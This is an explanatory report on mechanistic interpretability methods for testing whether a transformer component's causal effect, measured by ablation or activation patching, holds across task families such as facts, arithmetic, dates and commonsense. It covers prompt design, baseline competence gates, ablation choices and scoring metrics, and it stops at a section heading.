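# Testing Whether a Model Component's Causal Effect Holds Across Task Families

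## What it means for a component's effect to persist across tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. In the standard experiment on a language model, the experimenter removes one part's contribution while the model runs and records how much worse the answers become on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test questions. If the answers become clearly worse, the part matters for those questions. Many papers then name the part after what it supposedly does in general, although the experiment covered only one benchmark.

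Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to estimate how often the wording of claims goes beyond the evidence. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the reported method supports. One recurring pattern was generalizing a finding from a single set of prompts beyond that set. The estimate comes from a pilot study that assigned a strength to common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some writers use those verbs loosely, so the estimate is a better measure of room for misunderstanding than of error. On their account, removing a component supports a claim about the average change in a score over the prompts tested, and a broader claim needs other kinds of prompts.

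### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers.

Each transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer, and this report calls each head and each MLP layer a component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head at a given position assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the linearly transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the vector at its own position (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). An MLP (multilayer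 perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

Every component adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

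$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \text{(sum of the attention heads' outputs)} + \text{(the MLP layer's output)}.$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a high probability.

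Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it contributes directly to the logits. It also contributes indirectly, because every later layer takes the residual stream as input. Removing a head from layer 3 of a 12-layer model therefore changes what layers 4 to 12 compute, and a measurement at the output combines the direct and indirect effects.

### The effect of a component

An intervention is a change that the experimenter makes to the model's activations, the numbers that its components produce during a run, while leaving the prompt and the trained weights alone. Let $f$ be a task family, a group of tasks that call for the same kind of answer, such as factual recall or arithmetic. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be prompts from that family, and let $s(x)$ be a score for the model's output on prompt $x$, for instance the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right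 answer. The effect of component $c$ on family $f$ is then

$$E_f(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,s(x_i) - s(x_i \text{ with } c \text{ removed})\,\big].$$

A component has a positive effect if the model does worse without it. Experimenters can remove a component by setting its contribution to zero, to its average value, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. The measured effect depends on the removal method and the score, so both have to stay the same across task families.

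Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on short sequences of words with the first three repeated at the end, where the right answer was the fourth word. Huang removed each head in turn, selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the prompts, and measured those heads again on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), leaving the word with about two thirds of its former probability.

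Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt. The experimenter writes a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt that differs in the detail that determines the answer, "The Louvre is in". The model runs on the corrupted prompt while the experimenter stores the component's activation. It then runs on the clean prompt, with the stored activation in place of the component's own. The effect has the same form as before:

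$$E_f^{\text{patch}}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,s(x_i) - s(x_i \text{ with } c \text{ set to its value on the corrupted } x_i')\,\big].$$

Putting a head's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run lowers the probability of "Rome" if the head's output depends on which landmark the prompt names. If the output depends only on something the two prompts share, such as the English language, the swap changes nothing. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) prefer patching to plain removal in most situations. They also warn that the reverse, putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, can give a different answer. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Rome", corrupting one in the clean run doesn't stop the model from producing it, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings "Rome" back.

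The method came into language-model research from causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. For example, if a drug's side effects lead a patient to take aspirin, the analysis separates the drug's own effect from the effect of the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then used the method to trace facts. They added noise to the subject's name in a prompt and restored one internal state at a time to find which ones brought back the right answer.

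Vig and colleagues pointed out that a model can run on the same prompt with and without the head, whereas nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug. Each bracket in the two formulas is therefore an exact difference for that prompt, and the only uncertainty is about which prompts the average should represent.

### Four claims behind one phrase

Suppose an experimenter removes one head from a model and finds that the log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.50 on 500 questions about capitals and birthplaces. The experimenter's paper labels it a "knowledge head". Suppose also that removing an arbitrary head from the same layer changes the log-probability by about 0.03 in either direction. The table gives four invented results for the same head on three other task families.

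| Facts | Arithmetic | Dates and times | Commonsense | Claim that the row refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.52 | The head matters in every family |
| 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.46 | 0.52 | Its effect has the same direction in every family |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Its effect has a similar size in every family |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | None of these three; whether it does the same job stays open |

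The original benchmark supplied only the first column, which is identical in all four rows.

The head matters in every family only if removing it has a clearly larger effect in each one than removing an arbitrary head. An effect of 0.01 on arithmetic refutes this, provided that the model can do the arithmetic and the experimenter used enough prompts to detect an effect worth caring about. GPT-2 small solved none of the 200 addition problems in Huang's experiment, so removing a head could not have lowered its accuracy. Redundancy can also make a head's effect look small. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until the experimenter disables the main head and then make up part of the loss, about 70 percent of it in one study they cite. A head with a small measured effect may therefore contribute a good deal in the intact model, though it would still be false to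 claim that removing it matters.

A single benchmark can't show whether a component's effect persists across task families, because it contains only one family, and it may not fully cover that one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to carry out one task, on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, drawn from four tasks and three models. The circuit found on each variant accounted for the model's behaviour on the other in only 43 pairs. This doesn't settle the matter for single heads, because a circuit can fail the test even if some of its heads matter in both variants. But it suggests that testing a component on one set of arithmetic problems may not show how it affects arithmetic in general.

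A head can also matter in every family but help in one and harm in another. In the second row, removing the head improves arithmetic. This could happen if the head raises the probability of proper names, which would help after "The Colosseum is in" and hurt after "17 + 5 =". Heimersheim and Nanda cite two studies in which particular heads consistently lowered performance on the task being studied. A reliably negative effect in one family and a positive effect in another refute the claim that the effect has a common direction. A single benchmark can't test that claim because it yields only one sign. Averaging across families can hide the disagreement, as in the second row, where the average of about 0.30 looks like a substantial general effect.

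Requiring effects to be similar in size is stricter, and it means little without a limit on how much they may differ. The effects in the third row range from 0.12 to 0.95, a nearly eightfold difference that would exceed most reasonable limits. A precise estimate on one benchmark is not evidence that the effect is similar in size on other tasks. Huang reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474 around the copying effect of 0.412, calculated by resampling the copying prompts. More copying prompts would narrow that interval but would not show how much the effect changes when the task is addition. The average effects that Meng and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, have the same limitation because they used only statements of fact, 1,000 in all.

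Effect sizes are also hard to compare when scores can change more in one task family than in another. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same contribution could therefore look like a large effect in one family and a negligible one in another.

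The last row is the most likely to mislead. Its effects are all close to 0.50, so the head matters in every family, in the same direction and to a similar degree. This does not establish that the head performs one general function, or that the function is supplying knowledge. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, the activations on a prompt like "The Colosseum is in" represent at once that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a place. Removing a head does damage if the model needs any of this information. A head that served English text in general, or the question-and-answer format, would also produce a very even row, and the persistence of its effect would then count against the name "knowledge head".

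Huang's five heads are close to a real example. They were the most influential heads for copying words, but removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems, by about 0.27 on average compared with 0.41 for copying. Removing five heads chosen at random lowered copying more than addition by an equally large margin in about 8 percent of draws, and in about 27 percent when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task. The heads have a real effect, but it is unclear from these data whether that effect is specific to copying or comes from general disruption.

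To refute the claim that a head does the same job everywhere, an experimenter has to find a difference in how the head produces its effect, such as the positions where it matters or the information it passes on. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in this way. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single head dominated the set whose removal damaged arithmetic. Restoring its activation at the prompt's own tokens repaired almost none of the damage, because the head mattered mainly at the positions of the answer. Further checks showed that the damage was not confined to arithmetic, so "helps to produce the answer" describes the head better than "does arithmetic". An arithmetic benchmark alone could not have separated the two descriptions, since both predict the same drop in performance on it. Likewise, removing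 the imagined knowledge head would hurt performance on questions about capitals whether the head looks up facts, favours place names or carries the subject's name to the end of the prompt.

A component can have the same function across tasks even if the size of its effect varies. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that responds to repetition. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of whatever token followed it there. Removing the head may have a large effect on a prompt that repeats a name and almost none on "17 + 5 =", where there is nothing to repeat. The head would then fail a test that requires effects of similar size across tasks, and even one that only requires the head to matter on every task, although its function is the same in both.

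### One model at a time

All four claims concern a single model with the same trained weights for every family, so "the same component" has a plain meaning. Layer 9, head 7 is the same set of numbers whether the prompt asks about capitals or sums. This meaning does not carry over to comparisons between models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same function at the same position in two networks, even if they share an architecture and training data. Trott suggests matching components across models by what they do, their relative depth, the stage of training at which they appear, their connections to other components, or the region of weight space they occupy.

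In a small experiment in the same paper, Trott tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a suite of open English-language models, using nine training runs with different random seeds at each of four sizes. These heads appeared around the 1,000th training step in nearly every run, but their location varied considerably more than their timing. A head that passed every test across task families in one of these models might therefore have no counterpart at the same location in a model of the same size trained with a different seed, and finding out whether a counterpart exists elsewhere in that model would take a separate study.

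## Choosing the task families and writing the prompts

Testing generality takes prompts from several task families, and the choice of families and the wording of the prompts strongly affect what the experimenter can conclude. Factual recall, arithmetic, temporal knowledge and commonsense make a reasonable set because they require different kinds of knowledge but allow answers of one word or number. The table gives two prompts for each.

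| Family | Subtask | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Landmarks | The Colosseum is in | Rome |
| Factual | Capitals | The capital of Japan is | Tokyo |
| Arithmetic | Addition | 44 + 22 = | 66 |
| Arithmetic | Subtraction | Twenty-five minus thirteen equals | twelve |
| Temporal | Order of days | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, | Thursday |
| Temporal | Facts that change | In 1999, the president of South Korea was | Kim (Dae-jung) |
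| Commonsense | Changes of state | The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets | warmer |
| Commonsense | Directions | Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is now to Ali's | north |

### What each family contains

The two temporal prompts share little except a connection with time. Finishing the list of days requires a memorised order. Naming the president requires a fact about a country and the year that determines which fact is right. Clock and date arithmetic, such as "90 minutes after 10:45 is", requires a calculation. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked only at facts that change. Removing two attention heads from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model lowered its average score on year-dependent facts from 29.7 to 25.6 percent and left its score on time-independent facts almost unchanged (61.8 against 61.7). They named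 such heads "temporal heads", but the experiment included no lists of weekdays or clock sums, so the name is broader than the evidence supports. Quirke treats date questions and sums with clock times as two separate families.

The borders between families are uncertain too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tests the continuation of ordered sequences on 118 prompts. At most 19 of them can concern days or months, since there are only 7 days and 12 months to start from; the others are ordinals and plain numbers. If a model continues "Monday, Tuesday" the same way it continues "14, 15", the weekday prompts belong with counting. Another of Xu's tasks uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is right. This task could be grouped with dates or with number comparison. Quirke calls the prompt families experimental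 levers and doesn't assume that they match any division inside the model.

Arithmetic problems can be grouped by operation, operand size, number of operands, and whether the sum involves a carry. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) balanced the last three in a set of 2,000 problems and wrote each problem in several formats. The 13 models' median accuracy was 87.4 percent on numerals, 36.4 percent on English words, 17.9 percent on Spanish words and 6.8 percent on Italian words.

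Commonsense is the least uniform of the four task families. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 46 language models with human volunteers on 11 categories of everyday reasoning, including versions of the two prompts in the table. The volunteers chose correctly between two options 71 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent of the time on items about the compass directions of nearby objects, such as a painting north of Ali. An answer key that people match only slightly more often than chance is a poor standard for a model. Experimenters who write their own commonsense items should therefore test them on a few people first and drop any on which people disagree.

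### Wording the prompts

A prompt can be an open completion, like every prompt in the table, where the model continues a sentence, or multiple choice, where it answers with the letter of a listed option. Multiple choice gives every family the same kind of answer and a known chance level. Open completion is closer to ordinary text, but a sentence usually has more than one sensible continuation. One of Xu's models, OLMoE, completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name on only 58.6 percent of prompts. It ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6 percent, because when its first choice wasn't the right name, it was usually a function word or punctuation. Studdiford and Lupyan avoid this problem by comparing the scores of two fixed candidate words, such as "warmer" and "colder", which keeps the sentence natural and the chance level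 at one half.

The prompt format must not differ systematically between task families. If all the factual prompts are open completions and all the commonsense prompts are multiple choice, a difference between the two effects could come from the format or the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) show how much the format can matter in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They wrote prompts for seven relations, such as a word and its opposite, in three formats, with 50 prompts for every combination. They then added up the outputs of the few heads with the largest patching effects to get a function vector, which can push a model towards the task when added to the activations on another prompt. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts pointed in nearly unrelated directions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the open-ended vector for opposites made "sweet" much more likely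 after "salty", while the multiple-choice vector mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

The remedy is to write every family in both formats, preferably using more than one dataset for each, since every dataset is phrased in its own way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose the four tasks of their benchmark *MIB* to vary in reasoning type, difficulty and answer format. Two of the tasks share a four-option layout. One consists of school science questions, and the other of questions whose answer the prompt has just stated, such as the colour of a box. The second task requires no outside knowledge, so a head that matters for it contributes to handling the layout or reading the prompt.

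Single-token answers keep the measurement simple. The experimenter reads one probability at one position, and the score doesn't reward guessing the end of an answer from its beginning, such as "Aires" after "Buenos". Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, don't always allow single-token answers. Xu wanted every word to be one token in three tokenizers and had to leave out all years beginning with 19, because those tokenizers don't split them into a century and a two-digit ending. Some tokenizers cut numbers into single digits, so "66" takes two tokens. For multi-token answers, Huang adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Huang also checks that the tokenizer doesn't merge the end of any question with the start of its answer, which would change the question's tokens. Requiring single-token answers creates a bias towards common words and small numbers.

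For activation patching, each prompt also needs a corrupted partner with the same number of tokens, because the experimenter copies an activation into the same position in the other run, and one extra token would misalign every position after it. De Varda and colleagues build their pairs by swapping plus and minus, and they drop any pair whose lengths differ.

The choice of partner decides which ability the experiment measures. If the partner of the prompt about South Korea in 1999 changes the year to 2004, patching a head shows whether its output depends on the year. If the partner changes only the country, to Argentina, patching shows whether the output depends on the country. Mueller and colleagues fix the partner of every prompt in advance for this reason. They note that replacing a name in the sentence about Mary and John with a random one changes the task from producing the right name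 to choosing it over the random name. If the partners change the subject in one family and the operation in another, the effects measure different things, and comparing them reveals little about the head.

Paraphrases of a prompt must have the same right answer, and the intact model must do about equally well on each. Studdiford and Lupyan's two framings of one scene don't meet the first requirement. When people were told that the soup was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, they often failed to say that the soup gets colder. When they were told that the soup got colder and had to say where it was, they did well. The second framing has a different answer and requires reasoning from effect to cause, so it is a separate subtask.

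Rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy even when the correct answer stays the same. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 to count how often one word appeared in a list of 20 words. Putting the question after the list instead of before it raised accuracy from 48.2 to 76.2 percent, with 500 trials for each wording. An effect measured with the question before the list would start from a much less confident model than one measured with the question after it.

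Keeping only the paraphrases on which the model does equally well makes the wordings look more alike than they are. A fair compromise is to set a tolerance for differences in performance in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and report how many paraphrases fell outside it. How much a component's effect varies across the remaining templates is a separate measurement.

### The baseline gate

An experimenter can't learn how a head contributes to a task that the model cannot do. Under the baseline gate, a subtask enters the analysis only if the intact model performs it clearly better than chance, and the experimenter fixes this rule before removing anything. Mueller and colleagues require competence as a general condition for mechanistic analysis, including competence on the corrupted prompts. They report that GPT-2 small correctly completes 92 percent of the Mary-and-John sentences, but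 solves none of the additions, 10 percent of the subtractions, and between 3 and 6 percent of the multiple-choice questions. A study of GPT-2 small could therefore reveal little about three of these four tasks. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scores between 71 and 96 percent on all four.

When a family fails the gate, the results should list it as "untested", because a zero would count as evidence against persistence. A failed family could also be mistaken for evidence of an effect, as might happen with the fall in log-probability that Huang measured on additions, none of which GPT-2 small could solve. Quirke likewise counts experiments that fail their validity checks neither for nor against a claim. If a head matters in three families and the model fails the fourth, the head has passed three tests out of three, and the claim should name those three families.

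The gate has to apply to each subtask and format, because a model can fail on one and still have a good average for the family. A model like the median one in de Varda and colleagues' study would pass on numerals but do badly in Italian. When they located circuits on numeric problems that the models could not solve, those circuits no longer predicted success in other formats, which supports excluding such problems from a search for important components.

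Published accuracies can't replace running the gate on one's own prompts. Xu reports that GPT-2 small gets only 13 percent of the Mary-and-John sentences right and prefers the right name to the wrong one on 57 percent, whereas Mueller and colleagues found 92 percent correct with almost the same sentence. Earlier researchers worked out a detailed circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, so Xu's low figures are more likely due to a detail of the prompts or code than to a lack of ability. An experimenter who relied on a published figure could wrongly exclude or include the task.

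With two answer options and 50 items in eight wordings each, the right accuracy threshold depends on how correlated the answers to the same item are. If all 400 answers were independent, the standard error around 50 percent would be 2.5 points. If the model always got all eight wordings of an item right or all eight wrong, there would be only 50 independent answers, and the standard error would be about 7 points. The 61 percent that Studdiford and Lupyan report for one recent model, gemma-4-12b, would be clearly above chance under the first assumption but not under the second. Resampling whole items, with all their wordings, gives an interval that accounts for this correlation, and its lower end should lie above chance. A further minimum of around 70 percent is a judgement call, but it leaves room for accuracy to fall. Accuracy near 100 percent can also hide damage if the experimenter counts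 only right and wrong answers.

### Answer formats that all the families share

If every prompt in all four families ends with a choice between A and B, a head in the last layers may do nothing except help turn the model's preferred option into a letter. Removing it would hurt performance on all four families about equally, so its effect would seem to hold across them. But that consistency would come from the answer format, the only thing the prompts have in common. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found that heads chosen on symbolic yes/no prompts also affected yes/no questions in plain English. They could not tell whether this was because the same heads handled the evidence in both cases or because they helped produce the answer in both.

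Open completions reduce the problem, since the answers are place names in one family and numbers in another. They don't remove it entirely, because "Rome", "Tokyo" and "Kim" are all capitalised names, and a head that favours names would help with all of them. In the multiple-choice half of the prompts, the experimenter can vary the labels (A and B, 1 and 2, yes and no) and put the right answer in each position equally often. Li and colleagues also ask each question in both directions, so a model that always answers "yes" gets one of the two wrong. If removing a head hurts performance on the coloured-box questions as much as on multiple-choice science questions, the result gives no reason to link the head to science knowledge.

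### What four families can stand for

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark warned other language researchers against testing many people on a few chosen words and then drawing conclusions about all words. Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman, in which people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some of each, tests many volunteers and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds an equally significant advantage for verbs. Each result holds only for the words tested, but recruiting more volunteers would make both experimenters more confident that their result holds for English in general.

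Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that the two usual tests, one ignoring differences between words and the other ignoring differences between people, could in extreme cases give false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Ball and colleagues describe a similar problem with language models. The ordinary margin of error for 48.2 percent on 500 trials is about 4.4 points, but changing the wording moved the result by 28 points, so the ordinary margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty.

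The statistical remedy is to treat the chosen words, templates or datasets as random effects, meaning draws from a larger population whose spread the analysis estimates. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) does this for the templates of arithmetic problems, alongside models and languages. *DEPART* (2026) compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, but it leaves out the joint interaction of model, benchmark and language because, with only one result per combination, that interaction can't be distinguished from noise. Task families have the same problem. With one dataset for arithmetic and one for facts, a difference between the families is also a difference between two datasets, and no analysis can separate them afterwards. Using several subtasks per family makes it possible to separate them.

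Four families give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies across families. If effects on families followed a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation calculated from four of them would run from a little over half the estimate to nearly four times it. These four were also not drawn at random. There is no list of all the tasks a language model can do, and experimenters tend to pick ones with short, checkable answers. The set leaves out translation, programming and long explanations. The results can support the claim that the effect held in these four families, but extending it to a fifth requires arguing that the fifth resembles them. That argument is stronger if the four differ in ways that might plausibly matter.

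It is essential to choose the families before seeing any effects and to include at least one in which the supposed function predicts no effect. For a head labeled "knowledge", sums in numerals are the most informative family, because worse performance there would count against the label.

### The size of the experiment

A balanced design might have 4 families, 3 subtasks per family, and, for each subtask, 50 items and 8 templates (4 open completions and 4 multiple-choice prompts). Putting every item in all 8 templates gives 4 × 3 × 8 × 50 = 4,800 prompts. Each prompt gets one forward pass (a run of the model on one prompt) with the model intact, one with the chosen head removed, and 100 with a control component removed, for a total of 4,800 × 102 = 489,600 forward passes. Activation patching adds 4,800 more for the corrupted prompts.

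Some subtasks cannot easily provide 50 items. A subtask on the order of days and months has only 19 starting points, so the experimenter has to show sequences of three different lengths to reach 57 items, which are far from independent.

The intact runs come first because they make up one percent of the total passes and determine which subtasks pass the gate. Each subtask that fails saves 40,400 further passes. If compute is still short, the controls, which account for 480,000 passes, can be run on 10 of the 50 items, reducing the whole experiment to 105,600 passes. The estimates of the chosen head's own effects remain as precise, but the control estimates become noisier, making it somewhat harder to distinguish the head from the controls.

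In a small model, it is better to measure each head's effect on every prompt once and reuse the results. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this would take 696,000 passes, counting the intact runs. Huang computes all the single-head effects this way, then draws 1,000 control sets from the stored results without running the model again. The method works for averages of single-head effects but can't measure the effect of removing several heads at once. With 500 prompts in each of two tasks, Huang's whole analysis ran in about seven minutes on a laptop processor, so the larger design would probably take about half an hour. Compute becomes a constraint for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are about sixty times larger and are also the ones likely to pass the gate in all four families.

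After the controls, the number of items can be reduced from 50 to 25. Templates should be cut only after that, and subtasks and families last, because extra items cannot make up for missing wordings and tasks.

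## Removing the component and measuring the effect on one scale

A head outputs a vector at each position, and removing the head means replacing that vector with another. The experimenter has to choose the replacement, a score, and a scale for comparing the effect across task families.

### What takes the head's place

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros to measure how well the model does when the head adds nothing to the residual stream. The head never produced this output in training. It may add much the same vector on every prompt, in which case the later layers learned to work with that vector present. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing a head that the task doesn't need can therefore disturb later components that it does need. In that paper's experiments, a reduced model built with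 zero ablation had to keep more of its components to perform well. The zeros must also be applied before the layer mixes its heads' outputs, since Huang found that they otherwise don't isolate one head.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a simple way to see the difference. Write the output of a head on prompt $x$ as

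$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the reference prompts and $\delta(x)$ is whatever is particular to $x$. Zero ablation removes both terms, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation therefore shows how much the model needs the part of the output that changes from prompt to prompt. It can make a head look idle when the head supplies something useful but constant, such as a steady push towards place names.

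An average activation can also leak information about a single prompt. Experimenters often compute a separate average for each token position, because a head does different things at the start and the end of a sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, noticed that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its last position is that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also did not ablate the first position in zero ablation, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads may attend to it when no other token stands out.

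The replacement can instead be the head's output on an unrelated prompt, drawn at random. This method, usually called resample ablation, inserts only values that the head really produces. However, the inserted output may give the rest of the network false information. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information. Suppose that a model chooses between two answers and relies entirely on one head to tell which of two prompts it has received. With the head's information deleted, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 nats. With the head's output from the other prompt, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss has no upper limit. Both experiments remove the same information, but the second makes the head look far more important.

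The result of resample ablation depends on which replacement prompt is drawn, so the experimenter should average over several. Li and Janson use the term when the replacement prompt is drawn independently, while other researchers use it when the replacement is the matched corrupted prompt of activation patching.

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the constant vector that harms the model least on the task. They find this vector by starting from the average and adjusting it by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or random draws comes from spoofing. However, the constant is tuned to one task, and tuning it separately for arithmetic and for facts would produce two different interventions. A comparison across families therefore needs one constant tuned on all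 of them together.

Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output on a matched prompt. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the head's usual output is necessary to keep the right answer. Patching doesn't measure the effect of information that the two prompts share, so a head can have a large effect under zero ablation and almost none under patching.

Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether the head's output is sufficient to restore the right answer. This can lead us to credit one component with computation done earlier in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random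 words, restoring the neuron's activation brings back the answer, since that activation already contains the result of the first step. Restoring only the head's output does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run would have identified both components.

Mean ablation is the most practical main method for comparing task families. Patching gives more specific information about what a head carries, but each family needs its own kind of corrupted input, and the size of the effect depends on that input. Any patching has to run in the same direction in every family.

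### One reference set for every family

Mean and resample ablation both need a set of reference prompts. If each family supplies its own, the average over factual prompts includes everything those prompts have in common, so mean ablation doesn't remove it. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every place name when the prompt is about a landmark, and adds nothing on prompts from the other three families. The table shows how much removing this head changes the logits of place names, assuming that contributions to the logits add up.

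| Replacement | Landmark prompts | Prompts of the other families |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.0 | 0 |
| Average over the family's own prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Average over equal numbers of prompts from all four families | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Replacing the head's output with its average within each family makes the head seem to have no effect in any family. Replacing it with the average across all families preserves the difference between families, but also pushes the model slightly towards place names where they don't belong.

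Researchers have used different reference sets. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from models on tasks such as addition and science questions, and averaged over the corrupted prompts of whichever task they were testing. That was adequate for checking that their main results didn't depend on zero ablation, but it means the vector replacing a given component differed between addition prompts and science questions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead uses averages from natural text when it measures how removing heads affects the prediction of 10,000 web documents.

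An average over natural text does not depend on any of the four families, so adding a fifth family later would not change the intervention. But ordinary prose looks little like "44 + 22 =" or a list of four options, so an average taken from it may itself disturb the model on such prompts. An average over equal numbers of prompts from each family, in both answer formats, would better match the test prompts. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter makes it before measuring any effects and uses the same vector everywhere. Since the families differ in prompt length, one average over all positions after the first is safer than a separate average for each position.

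### Choosing the score

Accuracy is the easiest score to understand but the least sensitive, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. Suppose the correct answer leads the next most likely one by 3 logits on every factual prompt and by 0.5 on every commonsense prompt. Removing a head that contributes 1 logit to that lead would change every commonsense answer but no factual ones. The head contributes equally in both families, and the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the size of the original lead.

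Probability changes smoothly, but it cannot fall below zero. If the right answer already has a probability of 0.03, no intervention can lower it by more than 0.03, so any harmful effect will look small on this scale.

Log-probability doesn't have this problem, and changes in it correspond to probability ratios, so a drop of 0.4 nats multiplies the answer's probability by 0.67, whether from 0.60 to 0.40 or from 0.03 to 0.02. But it understates what a head contributes in families where the model already strongly favours the right answer. If a model is choosing between two candidates and removing a head cuts the right one's lead from 6 logits to 5, its log-probability falls by only about 0.004, compared with 0.38 when the lead shrinks from 1 to 0. Log-probability also rises when a head favours a whole class of answers. A head that boosts every city name raises the score for "Rome" without helping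 the model distinguish Rome from Paris.

Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. It ignores anything that raises both equally, and it doesn't level off when the model is confident. When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, partly because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. They warn that it can improve even when nothing has restored the right answer. In a corrupted run the model strongly favours the wrong answer, and an intervention that merely damages the model pushes all answers closer together, which improves the logit difference. Looking at the two answers' log-probabilities separately helps catch this.

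In a study of several task families, the experimenter should choose wrong answers of the same type as the right ones, such as another city for a city or a nearby number for a sum. An easy contrast, such as "Rome" against "seven", produces a larger baseline difference than a harder one, such as "Rome" against "Paris".

Some researchers use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's whole distribution of next-token probabilities moves from the intact model's. This requires no answer key. But KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether removing a head helped or harmed, or whether the effect has the same direction in every family. All of these scores come from the same forward pass, so recording several takes almost no extra compute. Logit difference is the best main score for comparing families, with the log-probability of the right answer reported beside it.

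### How the choices change which heads stand out

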